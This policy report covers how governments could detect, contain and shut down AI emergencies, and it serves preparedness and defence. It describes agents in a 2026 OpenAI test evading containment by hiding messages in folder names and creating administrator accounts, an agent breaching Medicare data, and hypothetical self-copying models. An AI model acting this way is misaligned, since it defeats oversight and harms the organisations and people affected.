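Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early case for such plans in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They described three hypothetical emergencies: a model that escapes control while automating AI research, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who defeat a released model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, they asked how the US government would detect the threat, how it could respond and where it would fall short. Their ten recommendations included a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI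 emergency, auditors inside AI companies, agreed triggers for activating a plan, and regular drills. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil also asked what the government should do after a test showed that a model was dangerous. The 2023 executive order had told agencies to develop such tests but left that question open.

Later studies examine particular parts of a plan in more detail. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers detection, escalation and containment. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, from the AI safety group Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), proposes a severity scale and calls for emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect. CNAS (2025) focuses on coordination between federal agencies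 and companies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the most extreme cases, in which regaining control would be very costly or impossible.

None of these works evaluates a plan that a government has used in an AI emergency. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature and scored 12 scenarios drawn from it. CNAS reasoned from cyber security and other industries, and Gruetzemacher from nuclear strategy and automatic halts in stock trading. They all want governments to prepare before a crisis, but their agreement is weak evidence because the later works build on the earlier ones.

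### Detecting and grading an emergency

Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and that outsiders check little of this work. Models may also behave differently when developers test them. Outside checking is weakest for models that companies use only internally. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reported that the US government had no oversight of these models, which in early 2026 were about two months ahead of publicly available ones.

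Detection can work much better than it did at OpenAI in June and July. On 28 July 2026, monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute picked up unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. That hour doesn't include the time the activity ran before the alert. The institute's staff also had reason to be watchful, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier.

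Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview AI company employees regularly, which would give the government a source other than the company's formal reports. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried but don't know whom to contact.

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide how serious it is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues scored their scenarios on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), and derived three degrees:

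- **Deviation:** some harm, but less than the economic loss that US agencies use to define a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that is difficult but possible to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** human extinction.

These degrees help planners compare scenarios, but a duty officer could not apply them in the first hour because they depend on how the event ends. China's four levels, which depend largely on damage, have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead, from isolated incidents at level 2 to a breakdown of the control mechanisms at level 5. Its middle levels depend mostly on the number of incidents in products already in use, so it is unclear where an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory would fall.

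The three-level scale for companies' first reports would be more practical, because it uses facts the caller already has. If nobody knows how far the model has got, the duty officer should assume the higher level and set a time to reassess, perhaps four hours later.

### Who would lead in Washington

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the national cyber director's office to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow in cyber incidents. Security officials would have to work more closely with their agencies' chief AI officers and with CAISI. The plan's other main instruction on incident response was to set up the AI information sharing center, though some of the center's intended work has since gone to Gold Eagle.

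In November 2025, CNAS said the playbook update still had to be done and advised agencies to start by agreeing on a definition of "AI incident". Neither instruction specified who would be in charge during an AI emergency.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that has since discussed incident reporting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. Trump said the group would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. The announcement did not put the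 group in charge of responding to an emergency, and none of the named members is from the FBI, Homeland Security or the Commerce Department, whose staff would do much of that work.

If the emergency looked like a cyber attack, officials would probably fall back on a 2016 presidential directive that puts the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims, with support from the intelligence director's office. Health officials would lead if an AI-designed pathogen were making people ill. If a model had escaped but harmed nobody, no agency would be the obvious lead. Clayton could take charge because he has a direct line to the president, but his office normally plays a supporting part in such a response.

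CNAS recommended that CAISI be the lead agency for AI risks and that the White House science office and the National Security Council run a working group on AI and national security. CAISI has the right expertise, but its budget is roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS proposed raising CAISI's budget to $59.2 million, enough for 100 staff. Even with that budget, CAISI would struggle to direct the FBI in a crisis because it is a small technical office in the Commerce Department.

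A single White House official should therefore lead, with CAISI as technical adviser. Wasil cites the pandemic preparedness office as a precedent. Congress created it inside the president's executive office to advise the president, clarify which agency does what and run drills.

### Who can decide what

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks or whole groups of data centres, and class 2 measures shut down power or industrial production across wide areas. More senior people would have to authorise each step up.

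This is a sensible way to divide decisions, but it has a serious problem at its highest level. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, arguing that a response should work even when they work badly. Yet class 2 requires "extremely high-confidence verification", because cutting power and supplies could harm billions of people, and Gruetzemacher accepts that such confidence may not come quickly. Gruetzemacher suggests in a footnote that operators might need instructions to shut systems down by default if they could not reach anyone in authority. A false alarm during an ordinary communications failure could cause the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent, so a government should not adopt that idea without far better evidence.

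At the lower levels, speed matters more than seniority, so a duty officer should not need permission to warn a victim, call in technical staff or ask a company to preserve evidence. Each decision above those levels needs a named person to make it and at least one deputy.

CISA can already issue emergency directives that federal civilian agencies must follow within hours or days. It must use the least intrusive means for the shortest practicable time. In 2024 it gave agencies two days to disconnect a widely used remote-access product after its maker disclosed a critical flaw. CISA could direct agencies to stop using a dangerous model, but its directives don't bind private companies, except those running systems for the government.

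### Containing the threat and keeping it contained

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control, such as when automated systems react to one another too fast for humans to follow. These act automatically and reset quickly, and are modeled on the rule that halts stock trading when prices fall too far. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials should instead escalate step by step and hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone.

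The July 2026 incident had features of both categories. It resembled the accidental kind in that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power, and much of the danger came from many of them working together. But they also adapted when OpenAI broke up their collaboration. After staff rebuilt the package server and erased the agents' message board, agents made a new one by hiding messages in folder names, according to OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had regained administrator control using code and other material that earlier agents had left behind, so a circuit-breaker that reset once activity stopped would have failed.

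The episode supports Gruetzemacher's advice to remove a threat before lifting containment. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. A plan should require people who did not build the system to search for accounts and storage areas like these before anyone reconnects it.

Stix and colleagues propose doing part of the work in advance, by limiting what each AI system can access and what it may do without approval. An official with a current list of those permissions for the models used in hospitals or power companies can tell much sooner how far an incident could spread.

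### Telling the public, restoring services and learning lessons

Early announcements are often wrong about the scale of an incident. On 31 July ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that the July incident had affected more outside organisations than the company first reported. The first statement was still worth making because other organisations that might have been affected needed to check their systems. A government should say what it has confirmed, what it does not know, what people should do and when it will speak again.

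CNAS warns that one badly handled incident could turn the public against AI. Its example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but was followed by more than 30 years in which the US approved no new reactors. The comparison is imperfect because rising costs had reduced reactor orders before the accident. The warning is a reasonable argument for clear communication, but it could also tempt officials to play down a real danger.

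Recovery begins with deciding what can safely restart. OpenAI did not automatically allow its less risky cyber tests to resume in July, and it reopened its model work case by case. A government would face harder choices because its own measures might have cut off hospitals or payments. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate less over drastic measures if supplies of food, medicine and power can continue despite them. That is a good reason to pay for backups, although making a shutdown less disruptive could also make officials too willing to order one.

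The nearest American model for a review is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021. Its members came from federal agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. After Chinese hackers got into government email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, the board found that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the company could have avoided the errors that let the hackers in. But the board finished only three major investigations, its members worked part-time, and it could not compel companies to hand over evidence. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025.

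CNAS wants an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand evidence, and it wants legal protection for companies that cooperate with the board. Some members would come from the private sector, so the board would need firm rules to keep them from investigating their own employers or those employers' competitors.

### The first 72 hours: an example

Suppose late on a Friday night an American cloud company finds an unreleased AI model running on machines rented with stolen card details. Nobody knows whether a thief took the weights or the model copied itself. The timeline below is invented.

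| Hour | What happens | Named person needed | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cloud company's fraud team finds the machines and calls the government's emergency number | The cloud company's duty officer | None |
| 1 | The government sets a provisional severity level and calls the frontier developers | The government's duty officer | None |
| 3 | One developer matches the files to its own unreleased model | A developer employee allowed to admit that the model exists | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if the developer will not answer |
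| 4 | Three agencies have joined the call and someone must take charge | The incident lead | A standing presidential order naming the lead |
| 5 | The cloud company disconnects the machines from the internet but leaves them switched on to preserve evidence | The cloud company's head of security | Its contract with the customer |
| 8 | Investigators copy the machines | An on-call prosecutor and a judge | A search warrant |
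| 10 | Other cloud companies receive a digital fingerprint of the weights and search for copies | An official allowed to release the fingerprint | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act |
| 14 | A second cloud company finds a copy but will not disconnect a paying customer without a court order | A Justice Department lawyer with a draft petition | An injunction |
| 18 | Officials ask the developer to stop using its own copies until it knows how the weights got out | A company executive who can halt research | No firm power if it refuses |
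| 20 | A journalist calls, and the government and the developer each publish a short statement | A spokesperson on each side | None |
| 36 | Investigators find a copy on servers abroad | A contact in the other government | That country's law |
| 48 | The first cloud company wants its machines back | A technical expert who can declare them clean | The warrant, or another order that keeps them offline |
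| 72 | A full day has passed without a new copy, and the lead hands over to the recovery team | A reviewer who took no part in the response | Power to demand records |

Every row needs a named person, and an unprepared government could lose hours at several of these steps. At hour 3, a junior employee may have strict instructions not to discuss unreleased models. At hour 4, the agencies may wait for one another to act.

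The legal powers are weakest if the model copied itself. As long as a human might have stolen it, prosecutors can probably get a search warrant and an injunction against fraud. But if investigators establish that the model rented the machines on its own, there may be no person who committed fraud, and the second cloud company's lawyers could argue this. The developer might then have more success demanding the return of its trade secrets.

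The largest gap is at hour 18. If the model did copy itself, the developer's other copies could do the same, and officials would have no firm power to stop them. Even the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover an unreleased model. The powers at hours 3 and 10 also depend on laws that are about to expire.

Disconnecting the machines, preserving evidence and looking for more copies of the model all make sense in the first few hours, whether a thief, a foreign state or the model itself caused the incident. A plan should put these steps first and leave measures that depend on the cause until investigators know more.

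This timeline is probably optimistic. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to stop the first tests on its own machines, and it didn't have to persuade another company or a court.

### What tabletop exercises have found

CISA held two exercises on AI-related cyber security incidents, in June and September 2024. CNAS reports that participants in the first included the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and observers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The main publication from the exercises is CISA's AI playbook, which reflects what participants learned about sharing information but does not show how well they performed.

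RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about four exercises that began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Only the last session consisted entirely of people with government experience.

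The players first learned that a huge cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They thought the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but would need China's help to lock down networks if AI agents had. It could hardly do both, so players wanted the government to get much better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also found some measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

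In every session, players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and wanted to know which ones they could switch off selectively. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half. They wanted a detailed plan, and believed the government had not done the thinking needed to write one.

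The July 2026 incident supports the finding about attribution. Officials might have started planning the wrong response if Hugging Face had suspected a foreign government during the week before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

The exercises are much weaker evidence on other questions. They can't show how likely the scenario is, because the researchers chose it. The players' belief that current capabilities are inadequate is informed opinion, not a measurement. RAND invited many people because they worked on AI or were interested in it, which may have made them readier than other officials to accept the premise. Its note-takers also recorded needs that players only implied, so some findings depend on the note-takers' judgment. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario between sessions, so the four sessions are hard to compare.

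The scenario also skipped the stages that failed in July. When play began, 26 people had died and a meeting was already under way, so no player had to recognise a warning or persuade a superior to take it seriously. The report mentions no players from AI developers, although players expected to depend on developers for expertise.

A better exercise would start with the alert of 27 June. Players would see only what OpenAI's on-call staff knew at the time, and the organisers would record whether anyone raised the alarm. Other useful tests go beyond discussion:

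| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced night-time call | Whether the right person answers, and how fast | Whether they would decide well |
| Tabletop exercise | Disagreements about roles and missing information | Whether equipment and legal orders work |
| Legal drill, in which lawyers draft an order against the clock | Missing powers and evidence | How a judge would rule |
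| Live drill on an isolated computer system | How long disconnection really takes | How a model would react outside the test |
| Full exercise with the incident lead removed halfway | Whether deputies can take over | How people behave when lives are at risk |

CNAS suggests the government could also stress-test AI companies, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crisis. These tests would help show whether a company can do what it has promised, but the company should not choose the scenario.

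An exercise improves a plan only if someone fixes what it reveals. Britain's plans still centred on influenza after its 2016 coronavirus exercise.

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

An outsider can check for most of these without seeing any secret material:

- The plan names agencies but no people, or the people it names have changed jobs.
- Officials cannot say who would lead if a model had escaped but nobody had been hurt.
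- AI companies and cloud providers have no copy of the parts that apply to them, as happened to developers with the White House's August framework.
- The plan depends on a law that has expired, or on a power that government lawyers have never examined.
- Nobody has drafted the orders, court petitions or public statements in advance.
- The lead agency has no staff on duty at weekends and no money for the task.
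- Every exercise has ended in success, or the text has not changed since the last one.
- The plan has a procedure for imposing restrictions but none for lifting them.

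## Carrying out a shutdown order

With a good response plan, officials can deliver a shutdown order within hours, but the model stops only when someone who controls the computers running it carries out the order. That person may work for the developer, one of its customers, a cloud company or the owner of a data center full of rented machines.

### Where an order can take effect

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET guide for policymakers, describes several levels at which someone can intervene, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. The guide calls whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner", who may not be the developer. The table builds on the guide's examples.

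| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | The developer, or a cloud company that sells the model |
| Agent software | Block one "harness", the program that lets a model use tools | Cancel every password and permission the agent holds | The company running the agent |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network and cloud providers |
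| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data centre's operator |

If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, suspending an account or blocking an address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need several broader actions at once, which disrupt more people and require more coordination. Before issuing an order, they need to answer four questions:

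1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that would stop it?
3. Who controls that action, and how can officials reach them?
4. How will anyone check that it worked?

In the July 2026 attack, nobody could answer the first question until 20 July. The last question was also hard to answer, because OpenAI found one more saved version of its research model after work on the model had supposedly stopped. An order should therefore require the company to explain how it searched for copies, and someone outside the company should check the search.

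A new legal power to order a shutdown helps only if someone has the technical means to carry out the order. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models from different developers to classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The database contains many everyday harms, so the 80% figure does not predict what would happen in an emergency. But this difference suggests that legislators who want to stop dangerous agents need to require shutdown mechanisms as well as grant authority. The AI Kill Switch Act would require such mechanisms, but only from large companies.

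People may also fail to use a switch that works. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button without needing permission. A plan should therefore name the person who must act at each level.

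Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would rely less on people to notice a problem and decide what to do. Such procedures might have stopped the tests when staff misjudged the alert of 27 June. But if a false alarm shut down a public product, a hospital could lose access before anyone had considered the consequences. Developers could start by automating shutdown in internal tests, where no outside service depends on the model.

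### The six-step ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists the possible responses to loss of control in order of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer and the company running the system | Nobody is watching closely enough |
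| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of the credentials |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, exchanges where networks meet, and the data centre | Officials must reach many private companies, using unsuitable or untested laws |
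| 6. Cut off grid electricity | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is running abroad |

Private companies carry out the first four steps, so officials need their cooperation or a court order. At step 5, section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president power over wired networks only during a war or the threat of one.

Colgan and colleagues see step 6 as relevant only when the earlier steps have failed. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, be unable to act, or no longer be able to trust its own systems. People may also take too long to agree that the system is out of control. Several of these failures could plausibly happen together, and a plan should account for that.

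The steps run from least to most disruptive, but officials do not have to wait for one to fail before preparing the next. Lawyers can draft a petition against the data centre while technical staff are still calling the developer.

The ladder matters most in moderately severe emergencies, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened civilisation. Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system running on machines that officials can identify. They exclude systems that could re-establish themselves elsewhere faster than anyone could issue an order, because cutting the power would probably not stop them.

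### A system on rented computers

To show how responsibility can split, they describe a medium-sized firm that licenses a model from a frontier developer. The model's weights are not public, but the licence lets the firm run its own copy. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation centre, where many customers rent space and power. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments from them.

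The developer's licence governs what the developer may build and sell, but gives it no control over the agent or the machines. Cancelling the licence might make further use unlawful, but would not stop the agent. The firm can stop it, but its monitoring shows nothing wrong, so its managers may honestly believe that officials have made a mistake. The data centre can disconnect the machines, but it probably cannot see what they are running, and it has a contract with a paying customer.

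The AI Kill Switch Act would work badly in this case. Officials could order the developer to stop a model it doesn't control. The firm would probably earn too little for the Act to cover it, and so would the data centre, which sells no model. The British amendment NC12, which targets data centres, suits the case better but might not cover a private agent.

Perez proposes a duty for everyone in a position to stop an agent to maintain the ability to do so, and an emergency power over the infrastructure the agent runs on. In this example, the duty would apply to the firm and the data centre as well as the developer. Complying would cost small companies some money, though a data centre that can disconnect a customer for not paying already has much of the equipment.

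Contracts could help before any law passes. The developer could require each firm that licenses its weights to keep a duty officer on call and to let the data centre isolate the firm's machines when a named agency asks. The data centre would then have less reason to wait for a judge.

### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an escaped AI system if the United States had to stop one tomorrow. They think going to court is the realistic way to compel an unwilling company. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency like this, or account for computers in one building harming people thousands of miles away.

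American utilities generally have a duty to serve customers who follow the utility's terms. State rules often let them disconnect a customer without notice if the customer's equipment is dangerous, but those rules concern electrical hazards such as faulty wiring. A utility that disconnected a data centre because of what the computers inside were doing could face lawsuits from the owner and every other customer in the building.

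The main federal emergency powers over electricity serve purposes other than shutting down AI systems. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of electricity, mainly to keep power flowing during a shortage. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that authorised a distributor to direct large customers onto backup power if necessary. Such an order takes a data centre off the grid but leaves its computers running.

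Section 215A of the same Act may be an exception. Once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing, the energy secretary can, without a hearing, order measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The definition includes malicious electronic acts that endanger the grid. Officials might use the section to disconnect an AI system that was attacking power networks, although lawyers could dispute whether an agent acting without human instructions commits a "malicious act". The section would not help if the system were attacking only hospitals or banks.

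A 2025 Texas law provides for equipment that lets utilities remotely disconnect large new data centres during a severe power shortage. Legislators could allow the same equipment to be used for AI shutdowns, but they would have to set new conditions for using it and new limits on that use.

Grid operators have little authority over data centres. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, says data centres are not yet subject to the standards of NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid. On 16 July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of rules by the end of the year. Under the draft in Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, owners and operators of sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines would have to register. The register could give officials a contact for each large site. But running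 a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could be at a site too small to require registration.

### How backup power keeps a data centre running

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM lists three large transfers to backup power in the utility Dominion's service area around Virginia, two of which have detailed public accounts.

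On 10 July 2024 a failed lightning arrestor caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, and most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours. After about three voltage disturbances in a minute, some sites stay on backup power until staff reconnect them by hand.

On 22 July 2026 a power line failed, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of PJM's total load, left the grid in two waves. The owners returned them to grid power within 30 minutes, according to Wharton. An engineer who designs these power systems wrote in Power Magazine that in such an event a facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

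When a data centre loses grid power, batteries take over almost instantly and supply the computers until generators start. An official who gets a utility to disconnect the site must therefore also get someone to stop the generators. That will usually be the data centre's operator, but an operator willing to stop the generators could turn off the computers instead. If the operator refuses, disconnection will shut down the computers only when the generators run out of fuel and nobody can deliver more. This is a strong reason to treat grid disconnection as a weak backstop, even if Congress fixes the law.

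A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, a first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which pushed more data centres onto backup power. But PJM reported no significant effect on reliability and restored the balance within nine minutes, so the grid could probably absorb the planned loss of one site. Officials should warn the grid operator before disconnecting a site. NERC advises controlled reconnection because a large load returning all at once can also cause problems.

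*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as technically fairly simple when an AI system is confined to data centres. This is compatible with the Brown findings, because the paper also says that authorities must first know which hardware the system is running on. Once they know, a willing operator may be able to turn off the computers within minutes. Finding the hardware and obtaining the authority to compel an unwilling operator could take days.

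### What stopping a model does to those who depend on it

Companies increasingly use AI to manage power grids, transport and communications. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that a model failure at a bank may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-based control system at a utility may stop the electricity or water. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to take over. Each year without a backup could therefore make a shutdown order more harmful.

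AI also depends on power, water and telecommunications. If officials stopped a model that a utility used to run its network, the resulting power cut could affect other data centres, including those defenders were using.

Perez compares this problem with two older kinds of shutdown. Stopping everything at once in a chemical plant can cause the leak that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. If an AI agent is adjusting the pumps at a water plant, staff should first take manual control of the pumps, then remove the agent's access, and only then stop the model. If the agent is already causing harm, they may have to do all three at once.

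To keep some services running, an order could require a company to send every request to an earlier version of the model instead of withdrawing the service. Fable 5's safeguards redirected requests in a similar way during normal operation, sending those about cyber security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This works only if the earlier version does not share the flaw that prompted the order and the company has enough computing capacity ready to run it. A hospital using the service would also need to have tested its software with the earlier version, which may give different answers.

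Customers need their own plans for a shutdown. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to prepare for one that could disrupt their daily work. A hospital, for example, could decide in advance which tasks staff will do by hand and which can move to a different supplier's model. That supplier may lack capacity, however, if thousands of other customers switch on the same day.

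The developer may not know whom to warn. A hospital might use scheduling software whose maker accesses the model through a cloud company, so the developer's customer list would contain only the cloud company. Operators of essential services should therefore record which models their suppliers use and give the lead agency a contact who can receive a warning at night. The warning should say when the model will stop, whether a fallback will be available and when the next update will come.

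Officials must also decide whether to give notice before the shutdown. For example, if an agent were causing $2 million of damage an hour and an hour's notice would save hospitals and utilities $5 million, the notice would be worth the delay. If nobody knows how fast the damage is growing, officials should usually stop the agent's harmful actions at once and give notice before shutting down services that other people use.

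### Preserving evidence and restarting safely

Cutting the power erases a computer's working memory, which investigators may need. If there is time, staff should isolate the machines from the network, copy their memory and logs, and then turn the machines off.

The law provides little guidance on what happens after a shutdown order. Perez reviewed forty laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

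The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best example of a government-ordered stop and restart. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, an automatic filter, to block the method that had bypassed its safeguards. Linking the restart to a specific repair gave the company a condition it could prove it had met. But blocking one known method does not show that other methods will fail, so a restart also needs broader testing.

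An order to restrict or stop a model could include these conditions for restarting it:

1. The company has found the cause, or added a safeguard that works whatever the cause was.
2. Outside testers have tried to reproduce the incident, and similar ones, and failed.
3. The company restores service first to customers who could cope with another interruption. Hospitals stay on the fallback until the model has run safely for a set period.
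4. A reduced version of the order stays in force during that period, so that officials can stop the model again without starting a new case.

Hospitals that want the better model back immediately will dislike the third condition, but a second sudden loss could hurt them more than a few extra days on an older version. An independent technical body should decide whether the developer has met the conditions, because the developer earns money from an early restart and officials may delay for fear of being blamed if something goes wrong.

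### What officials and companies can rehearse

Much of this work can be tested on a small scale without an emergency:

| Rehearsal | Who takes part | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Move a volunteer group of customers to an older model | The developer, a cloud company and customers | Which services fail, and how long the switch takes |
| Isolate one customer's machines in a shared data centre | The data centre operator | Whether other customers lose service |
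| Turn off one test hall completely, including batteries and generators | The operator, the utility and the grid operator | How long it takes, and the effect on local voltage |
| Run a control room or hospital department for a shift without AI | The utility or hospital | Which tasks staff can no longer do |
| Restart a test system after an invented incident | The developer and outside testers | How long the checks take, and who is willing to approve the restart |

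Data centres routinely test whether their computers stay on when the grid fails. The third rehearsal tests whether staff can shut them down, which no one on site may have done before. Staff should run it in a hall with no live customers. Hospitals should be ready to restore the AI immediately during their own rehearsals.

A rehearsal can give officials realistic times to put in a plan, which they now largely have to guess. It can't show whether a judge would approve an order or how companies would behave when each hour offline cost them millions of dollars. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September 2026, would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents, according to McEachran. Those standards could specify which of these tests a company should run and how often.

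## Coordinating with other countries in an AI emergency

For most countries, the people who could shut down a frontier model work for a foreign company, and the computers running it are abroad. An Australian minister who wants to stop an American model must persuade the developer or the US government to do it. Either might agree, but only after someone has noticed the problem and told the right people in both countries.

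### Australia and the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released in November.

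| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI's security team recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| Record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email until the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | From 10 September | 9 days |

The email arrived at 2:42 am in an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia did not see it for almost 36 hours. Its staff began checking the flaw the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

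A better contact point could have cut most of the last nine days of delay, but OpenAI told no one in Australia for the first 83. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and the review set no start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled.

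If the agent had still been attacking Medicare in September, Australian officials could have taken the portal offline and blocked the agent's internet addresses, but they could not have stopped the agent itself. International law generally lets a country make rules about foreign conduct that harms it, but not enforce them in another country without that country's consent.

Australia had already run into this limit in 2024, when its online safety regulator told the social media company X to remove videos of a stabbing. X blocked them in Australia but left them visible elsewhere. A federal judge refused to extend an order for worldwide removal, partly because an American court would probably not have enforced it.

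Australia and Britain each have an agreement with the United States that lets their investigators demand data directly from American companies. The agreements cover evidence of serious crime, not shutdowns, and they bar demands that target Americans or American companies. For a shutdown, where a model runs matters more than which country it comes from. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute could quickly stop its own tests of OpenAI models in July because it controlled the machines.

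Decisions in Washington can also cut off other countries' access to AI models without warning. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took both models away from users worldwide.

### What Chatham House proposes

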